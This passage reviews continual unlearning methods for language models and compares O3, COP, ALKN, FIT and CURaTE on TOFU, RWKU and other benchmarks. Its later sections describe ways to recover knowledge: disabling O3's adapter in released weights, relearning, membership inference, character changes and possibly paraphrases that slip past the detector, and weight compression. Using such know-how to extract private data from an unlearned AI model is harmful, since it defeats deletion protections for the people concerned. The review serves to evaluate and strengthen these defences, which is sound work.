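The requests in ScienceQA and CLINC150 cover different subjects, so they avoid this problem. But Gao and colleagues seem to have measured forgetting only on the latest request. In the test of adapter size, for example, S.U. at rank 16 was 12.4% after the biology request and 0.4% after the physics request. By then, two-thirds of the questions the model had been asked to forget were about biology. If 0.4% were the score for both subjects combined, training on physics would also have removed nearly all the biology answers that remained after the first request,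 which is unlikely.

O3 overwrites its adapter at every request, so it is especially important to test whether the model still refuses biology questions or answers them wrongly after it has unlearned economics. Such a test is easy to add. *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) removes two classes at a time from an image classifier over four rounds and separately reports accuracy on the classes removed in previous rounds. Without a similar score, the tests of the orthogonality penalty cannot show whether the penalty protects earlier unlearning from later requests.

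### How much utility did the other methods lose?

Part of the case for O3 is that other methods do increasing damage as requests accumulate. Gao and colleagues write that PO and SOPO had lost 20% on CommonsenseQA and 30% on OpenbookQA, another set of elementary science questions, by the fourth ScienceQA request. Their own figures elsewhere imply much smaller losses:

| After four ScienceQA requests | CommonsenseQA | OpenbookQA |
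|---|---|---|
| O3 | 78.5 | 80.8 |
| SOPO | 76.8 | 77.8 |
| PO | 75.8 | 77.6 |

Gao and colleagues describe O3's accuracy on these two tests as nearly the same as the original model's. If so, SOPO lost about two points on CommonsenseQA and three on OpenbookQA, and PO lost about three on each. The stated losses are roughly ten times as large, so a misplaced decimal point could explain the difference.

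The main TOFU results don't show much cumulative damage from SOPO and PO either. SOPO's accuracy on real authors was 85.3% after the first request and 86.7% after the third, while its R.D. fell from 83.7% to 80.2%. PO's R.D. rose from 78.4% to 81.4%. The greater weakness of both methods in that test was forgetting less with each larger request. The clearest sign of accumulating damage is SOPO's nine-point fall in R.D. over the five smaller TOFU requests, even though it had a full retain set.

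## Do later tests agree, and is the knowledge removed?

Two papers by other researchers compare O3 with their own methods. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, by Belieni, Erthal and colleagues, measures forgetting over every request so far instead of only the latest. *FIT to Forget*, by Xu, Du and colleagues, tests sequences of up to 300 requests. Neither paper found O3 ahead on both forgetting and utility.

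### How the rival methods work

ALKN, the method of Wuerkaixi and colleagues, trains a copy of the model on the forget set to strengthen its knowledge of the material, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original model. A mask directs each request's changes towards parameters that earlier requests did not change. If the model has already partly forgotten a text, ALKN trains the copy less strongly on it, which limits cascading degradation.

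FIT skips text that repeats earlier requests. It chooses a harsher or gentler unlearning algorithm for each request, depending on how sensitive the model's loss is to the text, and updates only the most relevant quarter of the layers.

Belieni and colleagues' method, Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP), is an add-on for existing methods such as NPO. Like O3's orthogonality penalty, it is meant to stop new requests from disturbing earlier ones, but it works on the inputs to each layer instead of the output directions. Suppose a text from an earlier forget set produces the input x at a layer. A weight change ΔW leaves the layer's response to that text alone if ΔWx = 0. After each request, COP stores the main directions of such inputs as the columns of a matrix V. During later requests, it replaces the gradient G with

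G(I − VVᵀ)

which removes the part of the update that would act on the stored directions. Belieni and colleagues prove that if all of a text's inputs lie within those directions, the model's output for it never changes again. Their experiments only approximate this, partly because COP stores at most 256 directions per layer for each request. The method can also run out of room. At 256 directions per request, a layer with 3,072 inputs would have none left to change after twelve requests.

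CURaTE (2026), by Bae, Lee and Yang, doesn't train the language model at all. As Belieni and colleagues describe it, CURaTE compares each question with stored deletion requests and refuses those that are too similar. O3 falls between this approach and the methods that change the model's weights:

| Method | Original weights | How it limits damage to other knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| ALKN | Changed | Steers requests towards different parameters |
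| FIT | Changed | Skips repeated text and updates a quarter of the layers |
| COP | Changed | Keeps updates away from inputs of earlier forget sets |
| O3 | Unchanged | Uses a detector to scale an added adapter |
| CURaTE | Unchanged | Refuses only questions similar to stored requests |

Wuerkaixi and colleagues did not test O3, so the comparisons between O3 and ALKN below come from the other two papers.

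### Invented authors

Belieni and colleagues split ten TOFU authors into five requests of two authors each, as Gao and colleagues had done in their longer test. They used versions of Llama 3.2 with one billion and three billion parameters, and measured forgetting in three ways:

- **Answer overlap** is the share of the true answer's words that appear, in the same order, in the answer the model writes.
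- **Exact memorization** is the share of the true answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly when it is given all the true tokens before them.
- **Extraction strength** is the share of the true answer that the model can complete without a mistake after seeing the beginning.

Lower is better for all three. The results for the larger model after the fifth request were:

| Method | Answer overlap | Extraction strength | Exact memorization | Utility |
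|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.667 |
| O3 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.639 |
| GradDif + COP | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.566 |
| NPO + COP | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.571 |
| SimNPO + COP | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.600 |
| Refusal training + COP | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.477 |
| ALKN | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.040 |

SimNPO is a version of NPO that needs no reference model. O3 kept the most utility, and its answer overlap was close to that of three of the four COP combinations. But its exact memorization barely fell, and Belieni and colleagues conclude that O3 fails to forget effectively.

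Gao and colleagues judged O3 much more favourably, partly because their main TOFU scores covered only answers that the model wrote from scratch. A refusal is enough to pass that test. The exact memorization test instead gives the model the start of the true answer and checks the next token. For the question about Anara Yusifova's work, the model might be given "interpersonal relationships and" and have to predict "growth". O3 trains its adapter to begin with a refusal, but not to stop a true answer that has already begun.

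Ordinary refusal training has the same weakness. Without COP, it reduced answer overlap to 0.06 after the first request, but exact memorization was still 0.76. Some tokens are easy to guess from grammar, so even a model never trained on the authors would score above zero on exact memorization.

O3's extraction strength of 0.51 means that the model needed, on average, about half of the true answer before it could complete the rest word for word. With the COP combinations, it needed at least 88%. Someone who already had part of a private record might therefore recover the rest from the O3 model if they could make it continue text they supplied.

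The choice of measure does not explain all of the disagreement, because O3 also did worse on answers written from scratch. The word overlap between its answers and the true ones was between 0.55 and 0.63 after each of the first four requests, and fell to 0.34 only after the fifth. A refusal shares hardly any words with the true answer, so if O3 refused some questions and answered the rest as before, it would still have answered about three in five after the fourth request, when the overlap was 0.57, and about a third after the fifth. Gao and colleagues had found only 17% of answers correct at the end of their five-request test. Belieni and colleagues suggest that the detector missed many of the forget-set questions, leaving the original model to answer them.

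O3's earlier unlearning showed no sign of wearing off when a new request overwrote the adapter. Each request had 40 questions. If overlap on the first 160 had stayed at 0.57, zero overlap on the last 40 would have brought the average down only to 0.46. The average fell to 0.34 after the fifth request, so O3 must also have given fewer true answers to the earlier questions. The smaller model showed the same pattern. The new adapter may have refused more broadly, or the fifth detector may have recognised the earlier authors too. However, this is an easy case because every request used the same kind of refusal.

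### Real people

Belieni and colleagues also used RWKU, a benchmark of questions about real, well-known people whom the model learned about in its original training. They made five requests of four people each. On this test, O3 forgot well but lost most of its utility:

| Method | Answer overlap | Exact memorization | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.497 |
| O3 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.062 |
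| GradDif + COP | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.485 |
| NPO + COP | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.605 |
| SimNPO + COP | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.720 |
| Refusal training + COP | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.569 |
| ALKN | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.156 |

O3 never changes the original model, so the loss must come from the adapter acting on questions it should not affect. The utility score is the harmonic mean of four measures, two on questions about the other 180 people and two on world facts, so a single very low value can pull it down. If O3 scored 0.03 on both measures for the other people, as it did for the forgotten ones, and 0.7 on both for world facts, its utility would be about 0.06. The reported 0.062 is consistent with a system that refuses nearly all questions about people but still answers other questions well.

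The detector had little training data. Four people account for about 58 questions on average, all short and similar in form to the questions about everyone else. The detector could easily have learned to recognise questions about famous people in general.

False alarms could also add up over time, because any one detector can switch on the adapter. If each detector wrongly flags a share p of unrelated questions, and their errors are independent, the share that at least one of n detectors flags is

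1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, this gives about 10% for ten detectors and 45% for sixty. Real detectors would probably make overlapping errors because they share the same RoBERTa model, so the total would grow more slowly.

False alarms accumulating across detectors may have contributed to the decline on RWKU, but neither paper measured false alarms directly. Accumulation cannot explain the whole decline, because utility had already dropped from 0.497 to 0.273 after the first request, when there was only one detector. It could account only for the further fall to 0.062.

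### How fair was the comparison?

Belieni and colleagues ran each configuration with a single random seed and used no model with more than three billion parameters. They tried nine combinations of learning rate and penalty weight for O3, but did not tune its detector. On RWKU, they kept the detector settings from TOFU, which may have contributed to the loss of utility.

COP also had retain data, which O3 did not. On RWKU, the retain set contained the same questions about the other 180 people that were used to measure utility, which helps explain why three of the COP combinations scored higher than the original model. This makes the gap between COP and O3 look larger, but does not explain O3's fall from 0.497 to 0.062.

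ALKN's results are another reason for caution. In Wuerkaixi and colleagues' own TOFU test, which used the small model Phi-1.5 and five unlearning requests covering four authors each, ALKN's utility fell only from 0.524 to 0.453. In Belieni and colleagues' test, it fell almost to zero. The models and utility measures differ, but a gap this large suggests that ALKN is sensitive to its settings or does not transfer well to other models, and the same could be true of O3.

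### Up to 300 requests

*FIT to Forget* uses synthetic personal, copyrighted and harmful texts. It compares each method with a reference model that never learned the forget set. Forget Degree measures how closely the two match on the forget set, and Retain Utility does the same for the retain set. A perfect match scores 1. On Llama-3-8B, the scores were:

| Requests | O3: forget / retain | FIT: forget / retain | ALKN: forget / retain |
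|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.84 / 0.80 |
| 180 | 0.73 / 0.68 | 0.75 / 0.72 | 0.74 / 0.69 |
| 300 | 0.64 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.71 | 0.60 / 0.62 |

O3 started slightly ahead of FIT but finished behind it. On the larger Qwen3-14B, O3 scored 0.86 and 0.75 after 300 requests, while FIT scored 0.89 and 0.78. The margins of error were about 0.05, so the two methods were close.

Forget Degree falls when a method forgets too much as well as when it forgets too little. A system that refused every question in the forget set would score near zero, because the reference model would still guess. O3's decline on Llama could therefore mean either that it answered too many forget-set questions or that it refused too many.

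These results also don't show that false alarms accumulate. Retain Utility fell by 0.27 for O3, but it also fell by 0.18 for ALKN, which has no detector. If 300 detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated questions, independently of one another, together they would flag 95% of them, which is hard to reconcile with O3's Retain Utility of 0.63. Either the detectors made fewer errors than that, or they often made them on the same questions.

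The test may also have required changes to O3. The benchmark has only 600 texts, including the retain set, so 300 separate requests would average fewer than two texts each. That is too few to split between training the detector and calibrating the soft weight, as O3 usually does.

### Is the knowledge removed?

O3 withholds knowledge without removing it. Everything the model learned from the forget set is still in its frozen weights, and a soft weight of zero would make it all available again.

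Gao and colleagues defend this design in an appendix to *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*. They argue that exact removal is often unnecessary and impractical, because changing a very large model is expensive and repeated changes damage its utility. They add that users of a closed model cannot tell whether the company is running the unlearned version, whichever unlearning method it used. Cryptographic tools such as zero-knowledge proofs could show which system produced a reply without revealing the system's contents, and would work equally well for O3 and for a retrained model. They planned to add such checks to O3 but had not done so.

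Much of this defence is reasonable for a model that a company hosts on its own servers. Users see only the replies, so reliable refusals may be enough to keep a private detail from them. Training O3 also takes much less compute than methods that update the whole model. The argument about utility is weaker, since O3 kept more utility than competing methods on TOFU but lost most of its utility on RWKU.

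Cryptographic checks could prove that the detector and adapter ran, but not that the detector caught the questions it should have. They would also do nothing about the original model on the company's servers. A thief could copy it, or the company could build a new product on it without the adapter. A company that retrains its model or changes the weights can delete the old version, but O3 needs the original to work.

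The defence fails if the developer releases the weights, because anyone who downloads an O3 system can switch off the adapter and recover the original model without further training. The developer could merge the adapter into the weights before release, but the adapter would then act at the same strength on every question.

Gao and colleagues suggest that providers of open models train a new version without the unwanted data, which is an alternative to O3. They recommend O3 to people who use an open model and often need to unlearn things themselves. That makes sense if those users keep control of the system, because they are then in much the same position as a company hosting a model.

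Changing the weights does not guarantee removal either. Belieni and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could recover knowledge unlearned with COP, and they warn against treating COP as certified deletion. Still, recovering knowledge from a model whose weights have changed takes some work, while with O3 it only requires bypassing the added parts.

### How hard is it to get the knowledge back?

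Gao and colleagues tested O3 against three kinds of attack. One was a relearning attack, which trains an unlearned model on related material to restore the unlearned knowledge. After the four ScienceQA unlearning requests, they trained the models on OpenbookQA questions. Accuracy on unseen questions of the kind most recently unlearned (D.U.) rose from 14.0% to 17.7% with O3, and from 27.9% to 58.2% with SOPO.

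This suggests that O3 resists accidental relearning better than SOPO. But the attack was weak in one respect, because the extra training seems to have done some damage. O3's accuracy on OpenbookQA itself fell from 80.8% to 72.6%. The test also did not include turning off the adapter, the easiest attack for someone with access to the weights.

A membership-inference attack is a method for guessing whether a text was in a model's training data. Gao and colleagues used a version that looks at the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability, since these tend to be less improbable in text the model was trained on. They measured how well the attack separated unlearned ScienceQA questions from unseen ones, where a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The score was about 0.55 for O3 and 0.65 for SOPO. They gave no score for the original model, so it is unclear how much of this was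 due to unlearning.

The attack also targeted only the language model's outputs. O3's detector stores features that most forget-set texts would match almost perfectly, so anyone with access to the detector could check whether a text they already had was in the forget set.

The last attack changed characters in TOFU questions to make the detector miss them, but it had little effect. After the third unlearning request, the attack lowered the detector's AUROC from 93.0% to 92.2% and raised S.U. from 15.5% to 17.4%. Gao and colleagues did not try paraphrases, translations or indirect questions, any of which could change the wording far more. They also did not test questions that depend on earlier parts of a conversation. They acknowledge that RoBERTa handles long and complex contexts poorly, and say that the detector could not handle a user's request to forget particular topics from a chat history.

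*FIT to Forget* adds tests of relearning and of compressing the weights to four bits. Compression can bring back knowledge when unlearning has changed the weights only slightly. O3 kept a moderate Forget Degree in these tests on Llama-3-8B. FIT scored highest after compression and after relearning on a mixture of retained and unrelated data. O3 leaves the knowledge in the original weights, so compression tests only whether its adapter and detector still work at lower precision.
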